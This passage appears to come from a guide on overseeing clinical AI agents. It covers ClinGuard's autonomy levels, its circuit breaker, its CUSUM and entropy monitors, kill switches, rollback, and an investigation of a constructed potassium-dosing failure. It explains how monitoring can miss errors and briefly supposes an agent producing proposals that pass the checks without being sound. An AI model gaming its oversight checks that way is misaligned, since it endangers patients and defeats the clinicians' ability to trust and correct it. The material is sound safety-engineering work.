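When a review of overrides points to a fault in the software, the hospital has to decide how much of it to stop, weighing the risk to other patients against the disruption to care that was working. The table lists five responses in order of severity.

| Response | Example | Who may order it | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse one decision | Cancel one patient's spironolactone increase | The treating clinician, though any nurse or pharmacist may pause the order first | A specific doubt about this patient |
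| Withdraw one rule | Remove a rule that blocks referrals when a form arrives by fax | The physician who owns the rules | Several wrong verdicts with the same cause |
| Require approval for every action | The agent prepares each dose change and a doctor signs it | The medical director of the service, the senior physician on call, or an automatic trigger | A warning measure crosses its limit, or the oversight layer fails |
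| Suspend one function | The agent stops changing drugs that affect potassium but still books appointments | The senior physician on call | One serious error that could recur in other patients |
| Shut down everything | The agent stops in every department | The senior physician on call | A dangerous fault whose extent nobody knows, such as one patient's results appearing in another's record |

The more severe responses require evidence of wider danger, but none requires proof of the cause. A physician who waits for an explanation before suspending a function lets the agent keep making the same error.

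Mayo Clinic Platform's *Digital Health Frontier Column* describes how staff reversed one decision in Nevada, where an emergency nurse was under pressure to follow an AI alert until a physician changed the treatment.

Withdrawing a rule can make the system less safe, because the rule may also have been catching real errors. Until a replacement is ready, a person should approve the actions that the rule used to check. The hospital also needs to know where each rule is used. Parkview Health, an Indiana health system, has a process to inventory, evaluate, modify and retire its decision-support tools, according to Joseph (2026) in *Designing for Health*.

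In a full shutdown, the agent should stop before the oversight layer, so that it never acts unchecked. The log should keep running throughout.

### ClinGuard's levels and circuit breaker

ClinGuard can lower an agent's autonomy automatically, and it has a kill switch that shuts down a whole workflow. It uses three levels:

- **Level 0 (shadow mode):** the software drafts actions but carries out none.
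- **Level 1 (copilot):** a person approves each action before the software carries it out.
- **Level 2 (bounded autonomy):** the software carries out defined, low-risk administrative actions by itself.

Level 1 corresponds roughly to A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, and Level 2 to A3. The hospital grants a level for one type of task, in one version of a workflow, on one unit. In an example from Wu and colleagues, sending a referral packet can qualify for Level 2, while choosing the nursing facility stays at Level 1. To keep a level, the system needs a stable rate of blocked proposals, few rollbacks and on-time performance.

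The *circuit breaker* lowers the level when warning signals appear and sends the remaining tasks to people. Some signals come from a single case: an overdue task, a failed delivery, a missing acknowledgement or a cluster of vetoes. The software checks these as they arrive and is designed to respond within seconds. The breaker can also stop an action already under way. If the agent is sending a packet to three facilities in turn and the first delivery fails, the breaker can hold back the other two.

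Other signals appear only across many cases, such as a widening gap between patient groups, a change in the input data, signs of alert fatigue or an unusual pattern of verdicts. ClinGuard calculates these over a rolling window, seven days by default. These signals can lower the level for later actions but cannot stop an action already in progress, so after such an alarm a person should check the pending actions.

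The spironolactone error would have set off none of the single-case signals, because the order reached the pharmacy on time and the layer vetoed nothing. Near-misses can also trip the breaker, but only if someone notices them.

#### Detecting slow change

To detect gradual deterioration, ClinGuard uses a *cumulative sum* (CUSUM), a running total of how far a measure exceeds its normal value. A common form is:

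S today = max(0, S yesterday + x − μ − k)

Here x is today's count, μ is the normal daily count and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when S reaches a set limit.

Suppose a unit normally has four failed deliveries a day, the allowance is one and the limit for S is eight. One day with nine failures raises S to 4, and S then falls by one on each normal day. If failures settle at seven a day, S rises by two each day and sets off the alarm on the fourth day. A simple limit of ten failures a day would not detect this change.

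The normal value comes from the unit's period in shadow mode, and Wu and colleagues require a new one whenever the workflow, the rules or the agent's model changes. Any fault already present in shadow mode will be included in the normal value, so clinicians should review a sample of cases before the hospital accepts that value.

#### When the layer stops rejecting anything

A layer that approves every proposal may be checking an excellent agent, or it may have stopped working. ClinGuard looks for this with *consensus entropy*, which measures how varied the verdicts are:

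H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the four verdicts, and p is each verdict's share of the total. With 80% approvals, 10% revisions, 5% vetoes and 5% escalations, H is 0.71 with natural logarithms. If every verdict is an approval, H is zero.

Wu and colleagues expect entropy (H) to be low once an agent has adapted well to local rules, so the alarm compares H with the unit's own baseline. A separate alarm goes off if the approval rate reaches 100% when nobody has recently changed the rules, because the agent might be producing proposals that pass the checks but aren't sound.

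Entropy does not depend on which verdict is most common, so it cannot detect when two verdicts swap frequencies. If a layer went from 80% approvals and 5% vetoes to 5% approvals and 80% vetoes, H would still be 0.71. The breaker's check for clustered vetoes should catch that change.

The seven-day window may also be too slow. If it applies to the approval rate, the rate will reach 100% only a week after the last rejection. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs a month, the layer flags 6.7% of outputs, so the chance of 100 in a row without a flag is about one in 1,000. The agent produces 100 outputs in about seven hours. A hospital could check the layer after any run of 100 unflagged outputs, or send it a known unsafe test proposal every hour and confirm that it responds.

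#### Bench timings

In bench tests, ClinGuard's kill switch took 0.131 milliseconds to act. A breaker that responds to the rate of vetoes took 0.472 milliseconds once the rate crossed its limit. Nobody has tested the triggers in live care.

Restoring care takes much longer than stopping the software. In the spironolactone case, the patient was admitted three days after the wrong order. Using a kill switch at that point would not have removed the drug from her body or the tablets from her home. Staff would also have had to take over the agent's other work, such as reading that morning's weights for every enrolled patient.

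### Safe mode and kill switches designed before launch

In ADVOCATE, the supervisory agent is meant to monitor the clinical agent for dips in reasoning and, when necessary, trigger a "hard-stop analysis" and a transition to safe mode. To make this possible, ARPA-H requires the developers of the two agents to build a shared open-source protocol, with a delay under 100 milliseconds, that lets the supervisor take direct control of the clinical agent and change its settings.

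ARPA-H's description of the supervisory agent leaves open what the clinical agent may still do in safe mode and who may end safe mode. The numerical targets cover the supervisor's judgements and response time, but none measures whether safe mode starts when it should. The independent evaluator could add a test for this, using cases in which the clinical agent deteriorates and others in which it only appears to.

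ADVOCATE is partly for people who live far from a cardiologist, so if safe mode silenced the agent completely, a patient with worsening breathlessness might have nobody else to ask. A reasonable safe mode would stop all dose changes, keep emergency instructions on the screen and send patients' messages to a nurse. It could also continue medication reminders, but only for doses that a clinician had confirmed, because the agent might have set the others wrongly.

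EU law also requires more than an off switch. Under Article 14, the system must come to a halt "in a safe state", although RiskTemplate's *AI Kill Switch* (2026) calls the article's stop button a kill-switch requirement. The American Medical Association reports an example from its former president, Jesse Ehrenfeld, who needs to know how to switch off an algorithm if it controls a patient's ventilator in his operating room. The ventilator itself has to keep running when he switches the algorithm off.

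Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that health system leaders, including Parkview's Hasan Ahmad, want a kill switch designed before a tool launches. UCHealth in Colorado has an immediate kill switch and gives its agents no access to ordering, according to a Becker's article reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). Its agents work on documentation, patient flow, billing and scheduling, so a shutdown would leave a backlog of paperwork but no drug orders to trace. ADVOCATE's heart agent is meant to change prescriptions, so stopping it safely is much harder.

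A tool is also harder to stop once people rely on it. In *Health systems can’t easily ‘turn off’ gen AI after production* (Becker's Hospital Review), Umberto Tachinardi of UC Health in Cincinnati contrasts hospital systems with personal chatbots, which people can just stop using.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* notes that most academic medical centres designed their governance for AI that only advises, so existing procedures may not help much. A hospital can remove an advisory tool from the screen without leaving anything half done, but an agent stopped partway through a task may have cancelled a patient's old prescription and not yet ordered the new one. The switch's design must therefore specify, for each sequence of steps, whether the software finishes it, undoes it or hands it to a named person.

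### Running the agent without its oversight layer

If the oversight layer crashes or staff stop trusting it, the hospital can halt the agent or let it continue with human approval of every action. ClinGuard is designed to halt the agent automatically, but other systems may leave the choice to the physician on call.

The next table compares the two options for an agent with 10,000 outputs a month, or about 333 a day. It assumes that people need ten minutes to do a task themselves and five to review the agent's version, and that reviewers recognise 80% of unsafe outputs.

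| | Halt the agent | Require approval for every action |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 56 hours a day | 28 hours a day |
| Main harm | Late or missed care, such as an unread message about chest pain | About 40 unsafe outputs a month that reviewers approve |
| Better choice when | The agent itself is suspect, or reviewers cannot see the original evidence | Only the layer has failed, and enough reviewers are on duty |

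With the layer working, staff spend less than two hours a day on flags, and 20 unsafe outputs a month get through if staff handle every flag correctly. Human approval therefore takes about 15 times as much staff time and lets through twice as many errors. If a hospital has only two reviewers for 28 hours of work, they will have to rush and will miss more errors.

Larger services would find it harder still. According to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), WellSpan Health's AI assistant takes more than 140,000 calls a month, and a person reviews each one. At two minutes a call, the reviews would take about 4,700 hours a month, the work of about 29 full-time staff. A hospital that didn't already have such a team could not assemble one during an outage.

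Halting the system is more manageable if some of the work can wait. If 100 of the 333 daily tasks are urgent, staff can do those by hand in about 17 hours and postpone the rest. The hospital should decide before launch which tasks are safe to delay, since a tired physician on a night shift may not know.

Whether the agent should keep running also depends on why the layer was lost. A server crash gives no evidence about the agent's reliability, so it is reasonable to let the agent continue with human approval if there are enough reviewers. If staff distrust the layer because it passed a dangerous dose, the agent has also made a serious error, and the affected function should stop. For any functions that continue, the hospital should hide the layer's verdicts from reviewers, because a mistaken pass could falsely reassure them.

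### Undoing actions that are still reversible

*Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 articles and lists reversible actions among the proposed safeguards for human control. Whether staff can reverse an action often depends on how quickly they find it.

| Action | While staff can still undo it | Once they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Draft order | Delete the draft | It becomes a live order |
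| Live drug order | Cancel it and confirm that the pharmacy has stopped it | The patient has taken the dose |
| Referral | Withdraw the unsent packet | Another organisation has read the patient's data |
| Cancelled appointment | Restore the booking | The date has passed and the patient has missed the visit |
| Message to a patient | Retract it before the patient reads it | The patient has acted on it |

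ClinGuard attaches a rollback plan to each approved action and is designed to undo reversible failures automatically. For irreversible or urgent actions, Wu and colleagues expect a confidence threshold of at least 0.95, compared with the usual starting value of 0.9. The connection ClinGuard needs to write to a commercial record system does not exist yet, so nobody knows how well its rollback would work in a hospital. Vendors often restrict write access, without which ClinGuard could not undo entries in the record.

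A rollback also has to correct everything that used the wrong output. Xie and colleagues warn that one agent's error can spread through the agents that depend on it. If the heart agent writes "potassium 3.8" in a summary, a second agent may copy the value into a discharge letter. Cancelling the spironolactone order does not correct the letter. The identifiers that link events in the log can show which outputs came from the faulty one, if both agents use them.

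### Repairing harm that staff cannot undo

**Treating the patient.** Once a patient has taken a wrong dose, clinicians should treat the patient before anyone works on the software. For the spironolactone patient, that means stopping the drug, urgently repeating the potassium test, checking her heart rhythm and treating any problems they find. After a missed visit, someone should assess the patient by phone that day, because rebooking for next month leaves the patient's current condition unknown.

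The search for other affected patients should begin on the earliest date the fault could have existed, which may be weeks before the first known injury. If the laboratory changed its report format on 1 March and the patient was harmed on 20 March, staff should check every case since 1 March. They can compare the potassium value in each of the agent's summaries with the original laboratory result. The search has to include outputs that the oversight layer approved, and patients for whom the agent did nothing because it wrongly classified the result as normal.

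Suppose the search covers 600 patients and finds 24 with a wrong value. Staff should first call those who have kidney disease or take a drug that raises potassium. They should also count the patients they cannot reach and try to contact them another way.

Staff should mark the agent's wrong entry in the record as an error and add the correct value, with the date and their name, but keep the original visible. Deleting it would remove evidence needed to investigate the causes. Staff also have to correct copies in medication lists, letters and other organisations' files. Otherwise a clinician may repeat the error, and the agent may treat its own mistake as fact when it restarts.

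**Telling the patient.** A clinician who knows the case should explain what happened, what it means for the patient's health, and what treatment or tests she needs. The clinician should also say that one AI system changed the dose and another approved the change. The clinician should not wait for the inquiry to finish, but has to say which facts are still uncertain. Patients who took a wrong dose without apparent harm need the same explanation, since they may have had symptoms that nobody connected with the drug.

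### Correcting a false flag

When the layer has wrongly blocked sound care, a clinician should check the patient's current state and active orders before releasing each treatment, because a blocked order may no longer be right. In the earlier example, the layer blocked a furosemide increase at ten in the evening, and a nurse read the referral at seven the next morning. By then the patient's blood pressure may have fallen, or another doctor may have written the order by hand, so that releasing the blocked one would double the dose.

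Staff may also have to fix problems the delay caused. If a patient missed a dose of an antibiotic, the doctor has to decide when to give the next one. If the layer held up a discharge because it could not read a faxed form, the nursing facility may have given the bed to someone else. Sending the packet will not get the bed back, so a case manager has to call the facility and look for alternatives. Staff should also tell the patient why the care was late.

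Staff then need to search for every proposal that the same version of the rule blocked or changed. The search should include *revise* verdicts, which can be numerous. In ClinGuard's load test, 656 of the 674 proposals were revised at least once. For each changed proposal, a clinician should compare the original with the final version and decide whether the patient lost something useful.

The record needs correcting here too. If it still lists spironolactone as unsafe for a patient who tolerates it, later doctors may withhold the drug for years. Meanwhile, the owner of the rules can withdraw the faulty rule, or adjust its threshold and put the change through the usual tests.

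### Tests before restart

A restart needs stronger evidence than a stop, because wrongly leaving the agent off for another day usually costs less than repeating a serious error. The hospital should require six things:

1. **The known failures no longer occur.** The agent and the layer process the original failing cases several times, along with variations such as other laboratory formats. The inquiry may still be working on the deeper causes, but staff should be able to predict which cases would have failed.
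2. **The layer still catches other errors.** Wu and colleagues propose replaying a fixed set of local cases with planted faults. The replay uses stored proposals, so it tests the layer but not a repaired agent, which has to produce new proposals for the same patients.
3. **The controls work.** Staff trip the circuit breaker and press the kill switch using a test patient, then confirm that the pharmacy receives nothing and that the manual procedure starts.
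4. **No old actions remain in the queue.** A clinician cancels or renews everything that was pending at the stop, so that the restart does not release week-old orders.
5. **Shadow mode shows no recurrence.** By the rule of three, 300 relevant cases without the fault show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1%. If the agent proposes ten potassium-related changes a day, this takes a month.
6. **A named person approves the restart.** The owners of the agent and the layer both present their evidence, and the chair of the safety committee decides, because the service that wants its agent back should not make the decision alone.

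The agent should then return to service one level at a time, starting with human approval of every action. Duke's planned ClinGuard trial stops at that level and will not test Level 2. In that trial, a safety board will oversee the researchers' preset triggers for downgrading or shutdown. Changing the model or the rules invalidates the old CUSUM and entropy baselines, so those alarms are unreliable until the hospital has new baselines. Until then, clinicians should review a larger random sample of the outputs that the layer passes.

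## Investigating a failure and reporting it

Staff can repair a fault and restart the agent before anyone fully understands how the error reached a patient. An investigation still has to find out, because the repair may fix only one of several causes. In the earlier spironolactone example, the agent misreported a correct laboratory value. In the constructed case below, the agent reads the value correctly, but the value is nine days old.

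The patient has heart failure and takes 25 mg of spironolactone a day. The agent, working at level A3, doubles the dose without a doctor's approval, and the oversight layer passes the change. Five days later the hospital admits him with a potassium level of 6.9, high enough to stop the heart.

### Preserving the evidence

The physician on call first suspends dose changes for drugs that affect potassium. Staff then copy the decision records, the software versions, the rule settings and the log of the data feed that carries blood results. The feed's log is the most urgent, because feed software may overwrite its messages within days.

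After a failure, someone will probably want to tighten the oversight layer's rules the same day. If nobody has saved the old settings, investigators will be testing a different system from the one used in the patient's care. Shojaei and colleagues advise clinical teams to avoid local fixes during an investigation. Suspending the function protects patients in the meantime without changing the settings.

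Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, vendors have a similar duty to inform the authorities before they alter a system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause of a failure (European Commission, *Article 73*). The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists software updates, configuration changes, edited log files and disabled monitoring tools among the changes to consider. A vendor that updates its hosted model every week therefore needs a way to preserve the version that failed.

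### Rebuilding the timeline

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, nine days before the dose change | The laboratory reports a potassium of 4.4 | Laboratory system |
| Wednesday, 08:10 | A nurse takes a new blood sample | Sample barcode |
| 09:05 | The laboratory confirms a potassium of 5.6, but the data feed has stalled | Laboratory system and feed log |
| 10:00 | The agent reads the old value and raises the dose to 50 mg; the layer passes the order | Decision records |
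| 13:20 | The new result reaches the health record, which sends a message to the clinic's shared inbox | Feed log and message log |
| 16:30 | A pharmacist dispenses the tablets | Pharmacy system |
| Thursday, 08:00 | The patient takes the first higher dose | Patient's account |
| Monday, 11:00 | The emergency department measures a potassium of 6.9 | Health record |

The patient's chart could mislead investigators because it lists the 5.6 result under 08:10, the time of the blood sample. Anyone who opened the chart a week later would think the agent had ignored a dangerous result at 10:00, but the feed log shows that the result arrived at 13:20. Investigators need to know when each piece of information reached the person or system that used it.

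Investigators also have to compare the computers' clocks. A laboratory clock that runs ten minutes fast makes little difference when measuring a four-hour delay, but it could reverse the apparent sequence of an order and a result that were two minutes apart. Investigators can calculate the difference between the clocks from an event that both systems recorded, such as the sending and receipt of one message.

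### Replaying the decision

The investigators replay the decision on the frozen inputs, running each test of the agent 20 times. They test the layer on the agent's original proposal, so that a different answer from the agent cannot hide a fault in the layer.

| Change | Clinical agent | Oversight layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Raises the dose in all 20 runs | Passes the order |
| The fresh result, 5.6, replaces 4.4 | Raises the dose in 2 of 20 runs | Flags the order, because the limit is 5.0 |
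| The layer accepts results up to 7 days old instead of 14 | Not tested | Flags the order |
| A new rule holds the order while a newer sample awaits its result | Not tested | Flags the order |

With a fresh result, the layer would have stopped the order. If the new result had been 4.9, the layer would have passed the order anyway, and the late feed would not explain its decision. The replay also shows a second fault. The agent sometimes raises the dose even when it has a result of 5.6. That fault did not injure this patient, but the agent's owner still has to fix it.

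Software tests cannot establish whether the higher dose caused the admission. The patient's potassium was already 5.6 on the old dose, and his kidneys may have been failing. Two physicians from outside the service should judge what would probably have happened if the dose had stayed at 25 mg, and what would have happened if a clinician had seen the 5.6 that day and reduced or stopped the drug. If he would have needed admission even on 25 mg, the failure to act on the result did more damage than the dose increase.

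### Whether anyone could have intervened

The patient took the first higher dose 22 hours after the layer passed the order. Investigators should list everyone who could have used that time and what each of them could see:

- **The cardiologist** learned of dose changes from a weekly summary, which was due on Friday.
- **The pharmacist** dispensed the tablets three hours after the 5.6 reached the hospital's record. Her software showed the prescription but no laboratory results.
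- **The clinic's nurses** had a message about the result from 13:20. It sat in an inbox that nobody covered on Wednesday afternoons, among 60 others with the title "Result available".

Only the nurses could have seen the result in time, and none of them had the job of looking.

### Four causes with different owners

| Finding | Evidence | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Late data feed | The result waited 4 hours and 15 minutes | The team that runs the laboratory connection |
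| Missing rule | A rule for pending samples stops the order in the replay | The physician and pharmacist who own the rules |
| Loose threshold | The safety committee had raised the age limit from 7 to 14 days after complaints about flags | The same physician and pharmacist, with the committee |
| Unread message | Nobody covered the inbox, and the urgent message looked like the rest | The nurse manager who owns the escalation queue |

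The owners the hospital named before launch cover the last three findings. The laboratory feed had no owner because the hospital had considered only the AI systems and the people who work with them. It should assign the feed an owner.

All four findings can be causes of the same injury. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, the test is whether the harm would have happened in the same form without the malfunction. Correcting any one of the first three would have kept the dose at 25 mg, so each meets the test. If the investigators looked no further than the late feed, the layer would still pass the next outdated result, for example when a patient had skipped a blood test.

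Applying the test to one change at a time can also rule out a factor that mattered, so investigators should test some changes in pairs. Suppose the hospital had put a nurse on the inbox but left the titles alone. She might not have reached the message by 16:30. If the message had had a clear title but there was no nurse, nobody would have seen it. Neither change would have helped by itself, so testing them separately would wrongly rule out both the staffing and the titles.

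#### The last clinician to handle the case

The pharmacist was the last clinician to handle the order, so reviewers in a hurry might look no further than her part in the failure. Xie and colleagues cite research on human-AI teams in which people tend to take responsibility for failures, while the system as a whole gets the credit for successes.

A fairer test is to show her screen to ten other pharmacists. If nine of them also dispense the tablets, retraining her will not protect the next patient. The same reasoning applies to doctors who approve AI drafts. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health describes simulations in which 75% of physicians missed an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient. An individual should still answer for a choice she made with the facts in front of her, such as reading the 5.6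 and dispensing the tablets without calling anyone.

### Searching for similar cases

Investigators should search the records for other cases with the same cause, as well as for patients with the same injury. Suppose the feed has delayed 900 potassium results since the committee raised the age limit. The agent made a dose decision during 40 of those delays, and in six cases the late result would have changed the layer's verdict. One of the six is the injured patient. The other five came to no visible harm, and a search limited to patients admitted with high potassium would have missed them.

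The late feed also affected doctors who looked up results themselves, so the search should include decisions made without the AI. Other hospitals may lack the same rule for pending samples. Only the vendor knows which hospitals use its product, and it cannot warn them unless someone reports the case.

### Reporting inside the hospital and to vendors

Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a flag to its patient-safety reports so staff can mark whether AI was involved. Healthcare Innovation reports that Duke also has a central inbox for problems that are not safety events. Clinicians who understand AI join the review and work on the causes with the people accountable for the product.

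MedStar's reports include a similar option, but Ratwani calls it "a weak solution" because staff may not connect a problem with the software that caused it. In the potassium case, the emergency doctor sees a familiar side effect of spironolactone and has no reason to suspect an agent. MedStar is therefore working towards regular tests of its AI tools, modelled on a test that the Leapfrog Group, a US hospital-safety organisation, offers for decision-support software.

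A hospital can also avoid relying on the doctor's guess by having software compare every safety report with the AI logs for the same patient. If an agent or an oversight layer acted in the previous two weeks, the software attaches the run identifier to the report, and a reviewer decides whether the AI contributed.

The hospital also needs to tell the vendor about a failure quickly. The AI Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately. Under the draft guidance, that means within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). If the hospital cannot reach the provider, or gets no answer within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the hospital, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices, but a hospital can write the same deadline into its contracts now.

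#### Separate entries for the agent and the layer

The report should have one entry for each system, even when a single company sells both.

| | Clinical agent | Oversight layer |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | Potassium 4.4, nine days old | The same value and its age |
| Action | Raised the dose to 50 mg | Passed the order |
| Correct action | Wait for the new result | Hold the order |
| Type of failure | Unsafe output | Missed detection |
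| Contributing causes | Late feed; no check for a pending sample | 14-day age limit; no rule for pending samples |
| Other faults found | Sometimes raises the dose despite a result of 5.6 | None |

A third entry should cover what people received and did, including the unread message. If the hospital filed a single entry marked "AI error", it could not use its reports to count the layer's misses, and the layer's vendor might never learn of this one. Separate entries also show which parts worked. If a false flag caused harm, the agent's entry would record a sound output. If nobody opened a correct flag, the layer's entry would record a correct detection, but the agent's error and the human delay would both need attention.

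### Deadlines for reports to authorities

| Rules | Who reports | To whom | Latest deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | Market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU device vigilance | Manufacturer | National device authority | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration; 2 for a serious public health threat |
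| US device reporting | Manufacturer | FDA | 30 calendar days; 5 work days for the most urgent events |
| US device reporting | Hospital | Manufacturer for a serious injury; FDA as well for a death | 10 work days |

Both sets of EU rules require a company to report sooner than these limits once it has established a link between the product and the harm, or finds one reasonably likely. A company that is still investigating can send an incomplete report first.

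Article 73 of the AI Act will rarely require a report of a physical injury from AI in a medical device. For such products, it covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and injuries are reported through the medical device system instead. The draft guidance narrows the requirement further, to breaches that interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. A report might be required if an oversight layer repeatedly missed errors in the care of patients from one ethnic group.

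Article 73 formally applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the high-risk classification of AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028. No system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so duties such as those in Article 73 have no practical effect before then, according to Commission slides published as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). Systems already on the market by 2 August 2028 generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that some member states also still have to appoint authorities to supervise certain AI systems.

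The EU's device vigilance rules already apply, and they fit the potassium case well. *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), written by the member states' representatives on the Medical Device Coordination Group, counts a condition that requires hospital admission as a serious deterioration. It also covers indirect harm from a medical decision based on a device's output. The UK regulator, the MHRA, considers indirect harm the most probable kind for medical software (*Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents*).

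When several devices and drugs could have contributed, the Coordination Group wants manufacturers to assume that their device may have done so, and to report if in doubt. If the agent and the layer are both devices, each manufacturer should therefore report without waiting for the other to accept blame. High potassium is a known risk of spironolactone, so a manufacturer might call the deterioration anticipated and use the 15-day limit, but reporting within 10 days avoids a dispute over which limit applies. A proposed revision of EU device law would extend the 15-day limit to 30 days, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*.

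US hospitals and nursing homes must report certain problems with medical devices, but physicians' offices do not have to, according to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. The regulation, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 803.10*, gives hospitals ten work days to report. Manufacturers have 30 calendar days in most cases, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. A potassium level of 6.9 is life-threatening, so the hospital would have to report the case to the manufacturer of any medical device that may have contributed.

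These reporting rules apply only to medical devices. If the FDA qualified ADVOCATE's supervisory agent only as a development tool, the rules might not require anyone to report its misses, although the heart agent's manufacturer would still have to report a resulting injury.

### Near misses and harmful false flags

Suppose the pharmacist had been able to see the 5.6 and cancelled the order. Under EU device rules, the manufacturer would still have to consider what could have happened in less fortunate circumstances, such as without her intervention. If it could not exclude death or serious deterioration, it would have to report the near miss as a serious incident. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2023-3* (2026) describes the same approach in the current guidance. The cases of the five other patients from the search could also qualify as serious incidents.

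The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, whereas US manufacturers must report a malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it happened again, as Greenlight Guru's *21 CFR 803 Medical Device Reporting* explains. US hospitals do not have to report such malfunctions, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting*. A manufacturer may therefore never learn of a near miss unless the hospital chooses to report it.

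A harmful false flag can also be reportable. If the layer wrongly blocks a furosemide increase and the patient needs admission with fluid on the lungs, the harm comes from delayed treatment. The Medical Device Coordination Group lists this as a form of indirect harm. Staff may overlook the duty to report it because blocking an order looks cautious.

The manufacturer might argue that an error within the layer's advertised error rate is not a malfunction. A layer with 95% specificity will, on average, wrongly flag one in 20 sound outputs, and one with 90% sensitivity will miss one in 10 faulty ones. The Coordination Group gives this argument some support by defining a malfunction as a failure to achieve the intended performance. But the Commission's draft guidance on the AI Act lists misclassifications as examples of incidents or malfunctions, without requiring an unusual number of them. Device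 manufacturers must also report when in doubt. A manufacturer that decides an individual error is not serious must still watch for a significant rise in such errors and report it.

### How much AI-related harm the reports capture

There is no reliable estimate of how many injuries involved AI. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, but that total covers all devices and gives little indication of AI's involvement. Nicoleta Economou, who directs Duke Health's AI evaluation programme, said at an event covered by Healthcare Innovation that there is still no standard way to detect when AI contributed to a safety event.

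Cases can be lost at each stage of reporting, and these losses can multiply. Suppose AI contributes to serious harm in 100 patients. Staff file a safety report for 40 of them, recognise the AI's part in ten of those, and send five of the ten reports to a manufacturer. A regulator would then hear of at most five cases. These numbers are invented, but Penda Health's few safety reports suggest that many cases can be lost at the first stage alone.

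In March 2026 the FDA launched its Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which makes the reports easier to search and was due to replace the older device database in May. According to Reed Smith's *FDA AEMS*, it publishes reports in real time, whereas earlier systems had quarterly updates. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that AEMS does not change what companies have to report. An injury that nobody connected with AI will therefore still be missing. A rise in AI reports could also mean that staff have become better at recognising when AI is involved.

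### Liability for a missed detection

Most oversight layers are still prototypes, so courts have had little chance to decide who pays when one misses an error. In the potassium case, the patient's lawyers would have to rely on the general law of negligence and defective products, which gives them four possible targets:

- **The treating cardiologist** never saw the order, so the claim against her is weak unless she enrolled an unsuitable patient.
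- **The hospital** let the layer accept older results and left the inbox uncovered. Both were its own decisions, which makes this probably the strongest claim.
- **The agent's vendor** sold software that raised a dose while a newer blood test was pending.
- **The layer's vendor** sold a check that let the order through.

The claim against the layer's vendor is the most novel. The vendor can argue that the layer created no danger, because the agent would have raised the dose without it. The patient can answer that without the layer, the hospital would have required a doctor to review the order. US courts often recognise a duty of care when someone takes on a safety task and others drop their own precautions because they rely on it. The result may therefore depend on whether the court compares the layer with no check at all or with the doctor it replaced.

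The law is also unsettled on whether a published error rate excuses an individual miss. A court could treat the layer's pass as evidence that the doctor who signed the order acted reasonably, or as a reason she should have looked harder. US states differ on whether software counts as a product, which affects whether the patient has to prove that the vendor was careless.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. National courts have not yet applied these rules to an oversight layer.

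Xie and colleagues warn of responsibility gaps, in which an error passes through several agents and nobody can trace the harm to one component or person. The remedies they list from other researchers include secure logs and formal rules for dividing responsibility. With good records, investigators can establish most of the facts in the potassium case, because the replay shows what each system did. The court would still have to decide how much each party should pay.

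#### Contract terms

Ratwani says electronic health record vendors typically have hold-harmless clauses that leave liability with the health system, and he sees a similar pattern developing with AI. He wants shared responsibility so that vendors also have a reason to make their products safe.

Using two vendors also creates a risk that each will blame the other, or the hospital, for a failure. The agent's contract may require the hospital to run an independent safety check, while the layer's contract may say that the layer cannot replace clinical judgement. Before signing, the hospital should read the two contracts together and ask who would pay for a missed detection. It should require both vendors to provide access to logs and old versions and to join a shared investigation. These clauses can divide the cost between companies, but under the new EU directive a company cannot use a contract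 to limit what it owes a patient injured by a defective product.

#### Logs as evidence in court

The records in the potassium case would help the pharmacist and the cardiologist by showing that the pharmacist had no access to the result and the cardiologist had no notice of the order. They would harm the committee by showing that it doubled the age limit after staff complained. But the same entry could help to defend that decision if the committee had reviewed a sample of flags and recorded its reasons.

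Deleting the log is usually riskier for the hospital than disclosing it, because US courts can penalise a party that loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit. Once a claim looks likely, the hospital therefore has to stop routine deletion and ask both vendors to do the same.

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a US hospital can often keep confidential the material it prepares for a registered patient safety organisation, including its own analysis of a failure. This does not cover the medical record or other original records. A decision record that staff use in everyday care looks more like an original record, while the investigators' discussion of causes looks more like protected analysis. The hospital should store the two separately, because mixing them could make the analysis harder to protect.
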